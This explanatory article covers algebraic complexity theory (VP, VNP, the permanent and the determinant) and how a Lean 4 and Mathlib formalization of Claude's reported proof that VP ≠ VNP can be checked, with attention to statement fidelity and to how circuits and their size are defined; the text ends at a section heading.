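# The Lean 4 formalization of Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP

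## Background: the theorem and the proof checker

VP ≠ VNP is a theorem of algebraic complexity theory, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials. Roughly, a polynomial is in VP if a short computation can build it, and in VNP if it can be built by adding up the results of a short computation over exponentially many cases. The theorem is that some polynomials in VNP are not in VP. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979, and *A primer on the closure of algebraic complexity classes under factoring* (2025) still listed it as a long-standing conjecture.

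VP ≠ VNP is now a proved theorem. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that one of its internal Claude models had found and written. OpenAI released its own proof later that day (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Anthropic's paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", is accompanied by roughly 73,000 lines of Lean 4 code (Faisal, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, 2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can check every step.

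### Algebraic circuits and VP

An algebraic circuit computes a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results. The constants come from a fixed field, a number system with the four usual operations, such as the rational numbers or the integers modulo a prime. Bürgisser (2024), in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*, defines a circuit as a directed graph without cycles. Each node, or gate, either has no incoming edges and is labeled with a variable or a constant, or has exactly two incoming edges and is labeled with + or ×. The size of the circuit is the number of + and × gates. Subtraction needs no separate gate, because it is multiplication by −1 followed by addition.

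A circuit can reduce the number of operations by reusing results. Computing x⁸ as x·x·x·x·x·x·x·x takes seven multiplications, but a circuit can do it in three by squaring x, squaring the result and squaring once more. A circuit that never uses a result twice is called a formula. Bürgisser states that a formula for x to the power d needs d − 1 operations, while a circuit needs only about log d.

The circuit has to produce the polynomial itself, not just the right values. For example, over the field with two elements, x² + x equals 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1 but is not the zero polynomial, so a circuit that outputs the constant 0 does not compute it.

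The minimal circuit size of a single polynomial is a fixed number, so complexity theorists study families of polynomials f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and ask how the minimal circuit size of fₙ grows with n. A quantity is polynomially bounded if there is a fixed number c such that it never exceeds nᶜ + c. A family belongs to VP if the number of variables, the degree and the minimal circuit size of fₙ are all polynomially bounded.

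Without the degree condition, the definition would count some families as easy even though their values are too long to write down efficiently. *Algebraic Complexity Classes* (Mahajan, 2013) gives the standard example of a circuit that starts from x and squares n times. It has size n and computes x to the power 2ⁿ. At x = 2 and n = 40, writing down the value takes about 1.1 trillion binary digits.

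Two features of the definition of VP matter when writing it in Lean. First, VP requires a small circuit to exist for each n, but the circuits for different n can be unrelated, and no single procedure has to produce them all. Second, definitions that look quite different can describe the same class. Bürgisser, for example, defines VP by requiring the two inputs of every multiplication to come from disjoint parts of the circuit's graph, and then derives the version with bounded degree.

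### The determinant and the permanent

The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) gives the example of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which has determinant −2 and permanent 10.

For an n × n matrix, pick one entry from each row so that no two picks share a column, and multiply them. There are n! ways to pick, one for each permutation σ of the columns. The permanent adds all these products, and the determinant adds them with a sign that depends on σ:

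per(A) = Σ a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) ⋯ a(n,σ(n))

det(A) = Σ sgn(σ) · a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) ⋯ a(n,σ(n))

The permanent of a 3 × 3 matrix is the sum of six products, and the determinant uses the same products but subtracts three of them. For an n × n matrix, both polynomials have n² variables and degree n, so they meet two of the three conditions for VP. The third condition limits circuit size. The formulas don't settle whether either polynomial meets it, because they contain too many products to compute one by one. For n = 30, the number of products has 33 digits.

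Gaussian elimination computes the determinant quickly, in about n³ operations, by subtracting multiples of rows from one another until the matrix is triangular. This procedure is not yet a circuit, because it uses division and has to search for a non-zero entry to divide by, and a circuit cannot branch. Mahajan describes how Volker Strassen solved both problems in 1973 with a general method for removing divisions, which gives circuits with size of order n⁵.

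There are more direct methods. One, dating back to 1840, computes the determinant from traces, where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix A, it gives ½((tr A)² − tr(A²)) = ½(2ad − 2bc) = ad − bc. For general n, this method divides by n!, which is impossible in fields where n! equals 0. Berkowitz's 1984 algorithm uses no division and gives circuits of size of order n⁴ over any field, so the determinant is in VP over every field.

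Elimination works for the determinant because adding one row to another leaves it unchanged, but the same step can change the permanent. Adding the first row of the 2 × 2 matrix to the second changes the permanent from ad + bc to ad + bc + 2ab. In the determinant, the two copies of ab have opposite signs and cancel. The best general method known for the permanent, a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963, takes about n² · 2ⁿ operations, which more than doubles each time n increases by 1. For n = 30, that is close to a trillion operations, compared with about 810,000 for the determinant.

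The exception is fields of characteristic 2. The characteristic of a field is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or 0 if no number of them does. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so the stray term 2ab vanishes and −1 equals 1. Then ad − bc and ad + bc are the same polynomial, and the determinant and permanent are likewise equal for every n. Since the determinant is in VP, so is the permanent over these fields.

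### VNP and its hardest members

VNP consists of the families obtained by summing a VP family over all 0-1 values of polynomially many extra variables. In symbols,

fₙ(x) = Σ gₙ(x, e), summed over all e in {0,1}ᵐ,

where g is in VP and m is polynomially bounded in n. Each individual term is cheap, but there are 2ᵐ of them. Every VP family is also in VNP, because one may take m = 0.

The permanent is in VNP, and Mahajan writes out the sum that shows this. The extra variables form an n × n table y of zeros and ones. The summand is the product of two parts. The first is a test that equals 1 if the table has exactly one 1 in every row and column, and 0 otherwise. The second is the product over all rows i of Σⱼ y(i,j)·a(i,j), which picks out the entries of a where the table has a 1. For n = 2 there are sixteen tables. Fourteen fail the test and contribute 0, the table with its 1s on the diagonal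 contributes ad, and the remaining one contributes bc. The test is itself a polynomial, the product of all the row sums of y and a factor 1 − yy′ for every two positions y and y′ in the same row or column. The whole summand has size of order n³.

The extra variables correspond to a candidate solution in an NP problem, which is why the class is called VNP. Bürgisser finds the name slightly unfortunate, because an NP problem is to decide whether some candidate works, whereas a polynomial in VNP is a sum over all candidates. VNP is closer to #P, the class of problems of counting solutions.

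Valiant compared polynomials using a very restricted kind of substitution, called a projection. A polynomial f is a projection of g if replacing each variable of g with a variable or a constant can turn g into f. For example, a + b is a projection of the 2 × 2 permanent, ad + bc, because setting c = d = 1 gives a + b. The substitution adds no operations, so a small circuit for g also gives a small circuit for f. A family is VNP-complete if it belongs to VNP and every family in VNP is a projection of it, with only a polynomial increase in the index n. Valiant proved that the permanent is VNP-complete over every field whose characteristic is not 2, so if the permanent has small circuits over such a field, every family in VNP does too.

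The proof treats a matrix as a directed graph in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of the edge from vertex i to vertex j. A permutation then corresponds to a cycle cover, a set of cycles that together pass through each vertex exactly once, and the permanent is the sum over all cycle covers of the product of their edge weights. Bürgisser's account starts from a formula for the summand g and builds a graph whose permanent is g. (The definition allows circuits, but Valiant had shown that formulas suffice here.) An extra variable usually labels several edges of this graph, and in each term of the sum it must have the same value on all of them. To enforce this, the proof connects pairs of edges with three-vertex pieces of graph called gadgets, which make the covers that use only one edge of a pair cancel out. If the formula has size less than s, a matrix with 6s rows is large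 enough.

The gadget needs edges of weight ½ and −½, so the construction fails in characteristic 2, where 2 = 0 has no inverse. Given VP ≠ VNP, it has to fail there, because the permanent is in VP in that characteristic and so cannot be VNP-complete.

A theorem about every field therefore needs a second polynomial. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial has one term for each cycle that visits every vertex of a complete directed graph exactly once, and that term is the product of the variables on the cycle's edges. On three vertices there are two such cycles, one in each direction, so the polynomial is x₁₂x₂₃x₃₁ + x₁₃x₃₂x₂₁. Valiant proved that the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is VNP-complete over every field, including those of characteristic 2.

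### Valiant's conjecture

Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP over every field. Over fields of characteristic other than 2, the permanent family is VNP-complete, so the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

The conjecture also has consequences for the older question of whether a permanent can be written as a determinant. For 2 × 2 matrices, changing the sign of one off-diagonal entry is enough. George Pólya asked in 1913 whether sign changes would also work for larger matrices, and Gábor Szegő showed the same year that they do not. But the n × n permanent can be written as the determinant of a larger matrix, with 2ⁿ − 1 rows, whose entries are variables and constants. If polynomially many rows were enough, the permanent would have polynomial-size circuits, because the determinant does. VP ≠ VNP therefore implies that polynomially many rows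 are not enough.

There had been little progress on the conjecture. Bürgisser reported in 2024 that nobody could prove a lower bound of order n² log n on the size of circuits for the n × n permanent, which is only a factor of log n more than the number of variables. Claude's proof shows that the required size exceeds every polynomial in n, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

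P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Separating P from NP in the circuit version of this question would imply VP ≠ VNP, but nobody has proved the converse, so a proof that VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP. *Computational Complexity in Algebraic Combinatorics* (2023) states that the known implication relies on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis over the complex numbers. Algebraic circuits can only add and multiply and must produce an exact polynomial, while an ordinary program can manipulate the bits of its input freely, so a fast program may still solve a task that no small algebraic circuit can.

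### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a computer can check). Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013, and the current version, Lean 4, dates from 2021.

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, for natural number. A statement is itself a type, and its proofs are the terms of that type, so proving a statement means writing a term of that type. Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains this for the logical connectives. For example, a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

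The two lines below are an illustration and have nothing to do with Anthropic's code.

```lean
def IsDouble (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = k + k
theorem six_isDouble : IsDouble 6 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines IsDouble as a property of numbers. A number n has this property if n = k + k for some natural number k. Since this is a definition and not a claim, it needs no proof. In the second line, the statement is IsDouble 6, between the colon and the sign :=. The proof comes after the := and is a pair of the number 3 and the term rfl, which is Lean's proof that two sides of an equation are equal when they compute to the same thing.

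To check the theorem, Lean works out the type of the proof and compares it with the statement. It replaces IsDouble 6 by its definition, puts 3 in place of k, and confirms that 6 and 3 + 3 are equal. If the proof had used 2 instead, Lean would have compared 6 with 2 + 2 and rejected the line.

Now suppose someone had mistyped the definition as n = k + k + k. Lean would then accept the proof with 2, and the file would contain a checked theorem named six_isDouble that means six is three times something. Lean does not check that a theorem's name matches its meaning. To know what a theorem means, a reader has to read the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean together with all the definitions it uses. Statement fidelity is the question of whether the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem stated in words, and checking the proof does not settle it.

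Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a more serious example. It defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the proposition that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This proposition is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition still compiles, since a false proposition is a valid proposition, but Lean will not accept a proof of it.

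Lean's kernel is a small program that checks every step of a proof and whether the proof matches the theorem's statement. Almost everything else in Lean exists to help people write proofs, including the editor support, the flexible notation, and the tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. The finished proof must be a term in the kernel's own minimal language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, points out that tactics therefore don't need to be trusted, however complicated they are, because a faulty one can only produce a term that the kernel rejects. The same goes for a proof written by a language model. The kernel is also small enough that outsiders can write their own, such as nanoda, and check the same proof with it.

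The kernel accepts some propositions, called axioms, without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but any file can declare more. Lean's textbook shows the danger by declaring an axiom that False holds and then proving 1 = 0 from it. An account of a checked theorem therefore has to include the axioms its proof uses.

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, nobody needs to look inside it. In Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, and later theorems can use only the fact that a proof exists. A development of 73,000 lines is manageable for a human reader because most of it is proof, which the kernel checks. The reader needs to judge only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

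Most Lean developments build on existing libraries. Mathlib, the main community-built library of mathematics for Lean, held more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions by May 2025, including definitions of fields and polynomials in several variables, but its coverage is still patchy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* points out that a paper can skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work, while a formal proof has to spell out every step and can build only on the small part of mathematics already formalized. This largely explains why a 70-page paper comes with 73,000 lines of code.

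For statement fidelity, though, Mathlib's definitions matter more than its theorems. Human experts check what goes into the library, and Xena treats it as something a reader can trust. Somebody still has to read a definition of "circuit" that a model wrote for one project, because it hasn't had the many critical readers that Mathlib's definition of "field" has had.

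## What was released and which libraries it uses

Anthropic published the proof on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the vp-vnp folder of a repository named formal-math. Faisal says the folder contains the 70-page paper and 324 Lean files, which average about 225 lines each. The repository's eth folder contains an earlier paper and Lean proof on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had disproved the conjecture (Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026)).

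The files went online at 05:43 on 24 November, Beijing time, which was still 23 November in Europe and America. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI's proof followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later. OpenAI wrote in its change log that it had obtained the result on 6 November, but it offered no evidence for that date. In its README, it left mathematicians to decide who was first.

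### The paper and who wrote it

The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on circuit size. For some positive constant c and all large enough m, every algebraic circuit for the m × m permanent has more than

m^(c·(log m)^(1/3))

gates. The exponent grows without limit as m grows, so the bound eventually overtakes m², m¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of m. It grows slowly, though: to double the exponent, one has to replace m by m⁸. Antipov (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP. Искусственный интеллект Claude претендует на решение 47-летней математической загадки*, notes that the theorem covers the permanent over all fields whose characteristic is not 2, and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over all fields. The paper also extends the bound to circuits that only approximate these polynomials.

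The author line reads "Claude · Anthropic". Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic, the model that found the proof also wrote the paper and the Lean code, and the company's researchers helped with the presentation. AI models also judged whether the formal statement matches the paper. Anthropic has not disclosed which version of Claude did the work, how long it ran or how much computing power it used. The company disclosed more about its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, reporting in September 2026 that the proof had taken Claude 11 days.

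The paper draws on a lot of human work. 新智元 counted more than a hundred references, the oldest of which is a 1918 paper by G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. The list also includes work by Valiant and Strassen and a manuscript from OpenAI.

A mathematician who wants to know why VP ≠ VNP is true can start with the readable 70-page paper released with the proof. Proofs of this kind don't always include one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released three days earlier consisted only of Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a post from September 2026, Fortnow had already noticed researchers using Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

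### Statement.lean and Challenge.lean

Of the 324 files, Statement.lean and Challenge.lean are worth reading first. Judging by its name, Statement.lean holds the formal statement. Challenge.lean takes its name from the comparator, a tool that tests whether a Lean development proves exactly the statements in a separate reference file. By the comparator's convention, the challenge file is that reference, and it contains the definitions and the theorem but not the proof.

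Lean has a placeholder for a missing proof, the word sorry. Lean accepts a theorem with this placeholder but prints a warning. A challenge file for the toy theorem about 6 from the previous section would look like this (again, an illustration and not Anthropic's code):

```lean
def IsDouble (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = k + k
theorem six_isDouble : IsDouble 6 := sorry
```

A file like this contains no proof steps, so someone who wants to know what the project claims can read it from top to bottom. The separation also guards against mismatched definitions. In a development with hundreds of files, a definition deep in the code could differ from the one a reader has in mind, perhaps because two files use the same name for different things. A short reference file gives the intended definitions, and a program can then compare the large development with it.

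The reader still needs to follow the definitions down to familiar ones, and how far down those are depends on which libraries the formalization uses.

### The versions of Lean and Mathlib

The vp-vnp code very probably uses Mathlib. Without it, the project would have had to build fields, polynomials and matrices from scratch, and 73,000 lines would be remarkably few for that plus the proof. Reporters who covered the release did not name the versions of Lean and Mathlib, or any other library the code may use. A Lean project normally records these details in three files. The lakefile lists the libraries it needs, the manifest gives the exact revision of each one, and lean-toolchain gives the version of Lean.

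The exact revision matters more in Lean than in many programming languages. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that definitions and theorems written for one early version of Lean could break in the next, so volunteers constantly had to repair the libraries. Development has since become more stable, but Mathlib still renames and reorganizes its contents as it grows. A project that names its exact revisions will still compile with those revisions after the library changes.

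Anthropic published the vp-vnp folder as a research artifact. Faisal reports that the company does not maintain the repository and accepts no contributions. Anyone who wants to build on the theorem with a later version of Mathlib will have to update the code themselves or persuade a library's maintainers to take over the parts worth keeping.

### What Mathlib provides

Mathlib has most of the nouns in the theorem, if not the central one.

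A field in Mathlib is a type K together with its operations and proofs that they obey the usual laws. A theorem stated for any field K applies to the rational numbers, the complex numbers and the field with two elements without a separate proof for each. Mathlib defines division by zero to give 0, so in characteristic 2, where 2 = 0, the expression ½ is valid and equals 0. Lean therefore accepts a definition of Valiant's gadget with its weights ½ and −½ in that characteristic. The error appears only when the proof uses 2 · ½ = 1, which is false there.

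Mathlib uses a single property to define every characteristic, including 0. A field has characteristic p if, for every natural number n, the sum of n ones is 0 exactly when p divides n. For p = 2, the sum is 0 exactly when n is even. For p = 0, it is 0 only when n = 0, because 0 divides only itself.

Mathlib represents a polynomial in several variables as a table of coefficients. The table assigns a number to each monomial (a product of powers of variables), and only finitely many of these numbers are non-zero. For example, the table for ad + bc assigns 1 to ad and bc and 0 to every other monomial. Two polynomials are equal if their tables agree. Algebraic complexity needs this definition of equality because it compares polynomials by their coefficients, not their values. Mathlib also defines total degree and operations for replacing variables with numbers or other polynomials. A definition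 of VNP needs these operations to substitute zeros and ones for the extra variables.

In Mathlib, a matrix is a function that takes a row and a column and returns an entry. The entries can be polynomials, and Mathlib includes a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the variable x(i,j). It defines the permanent of a square matrix M as the sum, over all permutations σ, of the products of the entries M(σ(i), i). The formula in the previous section applies σ to the column instead of the row, but the two sums are equal because replacing each permutation by its inverse turns one formula into the other.

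With these pieces, the permanent as a polynomial takes one short definition. The following uses Mathlib's names and is, once more, only an illustration:

```lean
noncomputable def permPoly (K : Type) [Field K] (n : ℕ) :
    MvPolynomial (Fin n × Fin n) K :=
  (Matrix.mvPolynomialX (Fin n) (Fin n) K).permanent
```

For any field K and any number n, the first two lines declare permPoly to be a polynomial over K whose variables are indexed by pairs of numbers below n. The last line defines it as the permanent of the matrix of these variables. The keyword "noncomputable" means that Lean doesn't produce a runnable program from the definition, which doesn't affect the mathematics.

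Mathlib also defines the rank of a matrix A as the dimension of the space of all vectors of the form Av. Rank is a standard tool for proving lower bounds on restricted kinds of circuits. Such a proof arranges the coefficients of a polynomial in a matrix, shows that small circuits can only produce matrices of low rank, and then shows that the polynomial's matrix has high rank.

The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial takes a little more work to define. Mathlib has permutations and a definition of a cycle, so one can restrict the permanent's sum to permutations that form a single cycle through all n vertices. Mathlib also has logarithms and powers with real exponents, which the lower bound needs.

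### What the project had to add

The theorem is about algebraic circuits. Mathlib has long covered Turing machines, finite automata and computable functions, but as of 2025 it had no definitions of algebraic circuits, circuit size, VP or VNP. Unless they have been added since, a formalization has to define them itself.

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written and read by people who had no stake in Alpöge's proof. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean and Mathlib communities could therefore certify within a day that the code proved Mathlib's own statement. Mathlib had no existing statement of VP ≠ VNP, so a reader also has to work through the new definitions, even though the proof is less than half a percent as long as the Riemann hypothesis proof.

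The libraries lack theorems as well as definitions, so the project also had to prove every known circuit result the argument relies on, using its own definition of a circuit. Not all of the paper's hundred or so references add to that work, since authors also cite papers for history or comparison.

Earlier Lean code about algebraic circuits may have been available. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists results that an internal OpenAI model produced by 7 October 2026. Several are closely related to VP ≠ VNP: a cubic lower bound for writing the permanent as a determinant, and new bounds for depth-three circuits and a restricted kind of depth-five circuit. Only some results in the collection come with Lean proofs. If any of these three does, its code must define some form of algebraic circuit, or at least the determinant version of the problem.

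Other formalization efforts concern ordinary computation. A reader of Fortnow's post pointed to complexitylib, a Lean library of complexity theory written largely by AI. Another reader listed work in Isabelle, an older proof assistant, on universal Turing machines and on the Cook–Levin theorem, the founding result about NP-complete problems. None of this work carries over easily to algebraic circuits, because they lack the tape and moving head of a Turing machine.

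Using algebraic circuits rather than Turing machines probably helped. One commenter, who had formalized a universal Turing machine years before, said the team afterwards advised against doing it because it was too painful. Much of the pain comes from bookkeeping about tapes, which authors can skip in a paper but must write out in a proof assistant. Algebraic circuits are much closer to things Mathlib handles well, because each gate computes a polynomial, and the polynomial at a × gate is the product of the polynomials at its two inputs.

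### How long the code is

Fortnow's post introduces a measure of this called the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human-readable one. Fortnow suspected that the factor is very large in computational complexity, and that this is why so few of the field's theorems were in Lean. The Isabelle commenter reported factors of around 1,000 for some recent Turing machine results.

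The Lean formalization of Claude's proof has 73,000 lines for 70 pages of text, or about 1,040 lines of Lean per page. If a page has around 45 lines, that is roughly 23 lines of Lean for each line of text.

Among the other large Lean proofs of 2026, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, compared with 129 pages for Andrew Wiles's original proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives 17.4 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis proof. That proof has no paper, but Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. OpenAI's proof of VP ≠ VNP has 440,000 lines and a 30-page paper.

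| Lean proof | Lines of Lean | Pages of text | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP (Claude) | 73,000 | 70 | about 1,040 |
| VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI) | 440,000 | 30 | about 14,700 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 129 | about 101,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million | over 250,000 | under 70 |

The last column mostly reflects what the pages leave out. Read as a measure of how the code is written, it would make the Riemann proof by far the most concise of the four and the Fermat proof about 1,400 times as wordy, which can't be right.

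Suppose a paper has P pages of argument, each page takes r lines of Lean, and the code needs another B lines for background that the paper only cites. The ratio of lines to pages is then r + B/P. Two projects with the same r can have very different ratios if one needs much more background. If each of Wiles's 129 pages had taken 1,040 lines, they would account for about 134,000 lines, or 1 percent of the Fermat code, and the other 99 percent would be background.

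The numbers in that example are invented, but the background is real. Buzzard describes some of it in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Claude had to develop Fontaine theory, a set of tools for studying symmetries of equations over the p-adic numbers, and a substantial part of Barry Mazur's work on elliptic curves, while Wiles could take such things from the literature. The page count also has a more basic problem. The code follows a 1995 exposition of the argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, not Wiles's paper.

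The Riemann figure is misleading in the opposite direction. At 250,000 pages, the text presumably spells out much of the background that a number theorist would normally cite. Both the page count and the code therefore include that background, which makes the ratio much smaller.

Formalizing VP ≠ VNP seems to need comparatively little background that Mathlib lacks. Circuits are simple to define, and the algebra around them is mostly of a kind that Mathlib has had for years. This doesn't mean the proof was easy to find, since even a short argument from simple definitions can elude people for 47 years.

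Missing background can't fully explain the differences in code length, however. OpenAI's code is six times as long as Claude's, for a paper less than half as long, even though both VP ≠ VNP proofs start from the same field of mathematics and presumably had much the same library available. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's code covers only exact circuits and omits the paper's extension to approximating circuits. OpenAI's lower bound, exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), is also slightly weaker than Claude's, exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))).

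Part of the gap may come from the mathematics. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the two proofs as similar in some of their ideas but different at key steps, and one proof may be longer to formalize. Style may also contribute, because a model can prove the same small fact in ten places, or write out by hand what a tactic would do in a line, and the kernel will still accept the result. The reader who recommended complexitylib thought that heavy use of AI affects the size of such code much more than its subject does.

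## How a circuit is defined in Lean

Lean requires a circuit to be defined as one particular type, whereas a mathematician working on paper can redraw a circuit diagram in another style without comment. In early 2026, Lean users disagreed about which type to use. The debate started when Meiburg (2026), in *Parity is not in AC0*, announced a Lean proof about circuits of logic gates. Meiburg later listed five reasonable definitions, including layers of gates, a directed graph without cycles, and a list of gates. They all express the same informal idea, but they differ in how easy it is to build a circuit, prove something about every circuit, and count the gates correctly.

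How gates are counted matters most for Claude's theorem, because the theorem is a lower bound on their number. The Lean code below is illustrative and is not Anthropic's, but Anthropic had to settle the same questions to write its definition.

### A tree of operations

The simplest definition treats a computation as a tree. Lean's inductive types suit this well, because an inductive type lists the ways to build something:

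```lean
inductive OpTree (K : Type) (n : ℕ) where
  | var   : Fin n → OpTree K n
  | const : K → OpTree K n
  | add   : OpTree K n → OpTree K n → OpTree K n
  | mul   : OpTree K n → OpTree K n → OpTree K n

def OpTree.size {K : Type} {n : ℕ} : OpTree K n → ℕ
  | .var _   => 0
  | .const _ => 0
  | .add s t => s.size + t.size + 1
  | .mul s t => s.size + t.size + 1
```

A tree over K with n variables is either a variable, numbered from 0 to n − 1, a constant from K, or two trees joined by an addition or a multiplication. The function "size" counts the operations in a tree. Variables and constants have size 0, and the size of a joined tree is the sum of the sizes of its two parts plus 1.

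This count is too large when a circuit reuses results, as repeated squaring shows. The tree for x² has size 1. The tree for x⁴ joins two copies of that tree, so it has size 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Each squaring turns a tree of size s into one of size 2s + 1, so after k squarings the tree for x^(2^k) has size 2^k − 1. For k = 10, the tree has size 1,023, while a circuit that reuses each square needs only 10 multiplications.

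Any tree for x¹⁰²⁴ needs at least 1,023 operations. Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, and adding them gives a degree no higher than the larger of the two, so the degree of the result is at most the number of leaves (the variables and constants at the ends of the tree). A tree for x¹⁰²⁴ therefore has at least 1,024 leaves, and joining 1,024 leaves in pairs takes 1,023 operations. Naming an intermediate result doesn't reduce this number. In Lean one can let y stand for the tree of x² and then write mul y y, but the size function counts both copies of y, even if the computer stores it only once.

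A tree with this size function is a formula, which is a special kind of circuit. *Arithmetic Branching Programs with Memory* (2013) uses VPₑ for the class obtained by restricting the circuits in VP to trees. VPₑ therefore lies inside VP, and complexity theorists have long expected it to be smaller. Repeated squaring doesn't prove this, because after n squarings the degree is too high for either class. The determinant is a better candidate. It is in VP, but according to *P versus NP and geometry* (2009), nobody knew at the time whether it is in VPₑ.

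If a Lean file used tree size and still called the class VP, it would prove only that some families in VNP have no small formulas. That is weaker than VP ≠ VNP, and even a formula-size bound as large as Claude's would not imply VP ≠ VNP. As Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, one can convert every VP circuit into one whose depth, the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, is of order (log n)². Unfolding a circuit of depth D into a tree gives fewer than 2ᴰ gates. Every family in VP therefore has formulas of size at most n^(C·log n) for some constant C.

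Suppose someone proves Claude's bound for formulas instead of circuits, so that every formula for the m × m permanent has more than m^(c·(log m)^(1/3)) gates. The permanent could still have small circuits, because a polynomial with small circuits may need formulas as large as m^(C·log m), which is more than the bound.

Researchers have also found it easier to prove lower bounds for formulas than for circuits. *Lower Bounds from Succinct Hitting Sets* (Chatterjee and Tengse, 2023) reports that the best lower bounds known at the time were of order n log n for circuits and n² for formulas.

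Some theorems about circuits can be proved first for formulas, which are circuits shaped like trees. In *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, Wesonga (2026) did this for logic circuits of a fixed depth d that test whether an odd number of their n input bits are 1. Wesonga proved that the size of such formulas grows exponentially in a power of n, then transferred the bound to circuits with shared gates. The transfer works because unfolding a circuit with S gates gives a tree with at most about Sᵈ gates, which is polynomial in S when d is fixed. The circuits in VP have no fixed depth, so a proof about them can't use this transfer.

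Wesonga also lists OpenAI's Lean proofs of lower bounds for the permanent, some for arithmetic circuits and some for arithmetic formulas. So at least one Lean definition of an arithmetic circuit existed by September 2026, two months before Claude's proof came out.

### A list of gates

A shared result counts only once if the computation is written as a list, which complexity theorists call a straight-line program. Each entry is a variable, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier entries.

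```lean
inductive Gate (K : Type) (n i : ℕ) where
  | var   : Fin n → Gate K n i
  | const : K → Gate K n i
  | add   : Fin i → Fin i → Gate K n i
  | mul   : Fin i → Fin i → Gate K n i

structure Circuit (K : Type) (n : ℕ) where
  length : ℕ
  gate   : (i : Fin length) → Gate K n i
  output : Fin length
```

The number i is the gate's position in the list. An addition or multiplication gate at position i takes two elements of Fin i, which are numbers below i, so it can only use earlier results. This rules out cycles without a separate condition. Position 0 must hold a variable or a constant, since no gate comes before it.

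For x⁸, position 0 holds x, and positions 1, 2 and 3 hold mul 0 0, mul 1 1 and mul 2 2. The output is position 3. The list for x¹⁰²⁴ has eleven entries, ten of which are multiplications.

Yuval Filmus, a complexity theorist in the discussion that Meiburg started, preferred straight-line programs. Another participant, Johannes Tantow, had already written a definition of this kind in Lean for circuits of NAND gates. Tantow stored the positions as ordinary numbers and added a proof that each gate refers only to earlier ones, which has the same effect as Fin i.

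Shreyas Srinivas wanted to keep trees, because proofs by induction are easier on them, and to avoid double counting by giving every node an ID. The size would then be the number of different IDs. Filmus asked what would stop someone from cheating by giving every node the same ID. Srinivas replied that nothing did yet, and wrote a version that assigned the IDs automatically. Filmus found that this version gave different nodes the same ID. It numbered a node i and its two inputs i + 1 and i + 2, but then numbered the inputs of the left input i + 2 and i + 3. Srinivas later found a way to do without IDs.

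For a lower bound, letting nodes share an ID is a less dangerous error than using tree size. If every node can have the same ID, every polynomial has a circuit of size 1, so the statement that the permanent needs large circuits is false and no honest proof of it will pass the kernel. Tree size overcounts, so the statement stays true but becomes easier to prove, and the kernel check won't reveal the error. A reader of Claude's definition should therefore check most carefully for anything that makes circuits weaker, or their size larger, than in the textbook definition.

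People do confuse formulas with circuits. In February 2026 a contributor proposed a definition of circuits for Mathlib, and Filmus remarked that it defined formulas and called them circuits. A day later Filmus added that the contributor understood the issue and had explained it in the proposal. Srinivas thought it was too early to put any definition into a library, and that people should first try the candidates on real upper and lower bounds.

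### What counts towards the size

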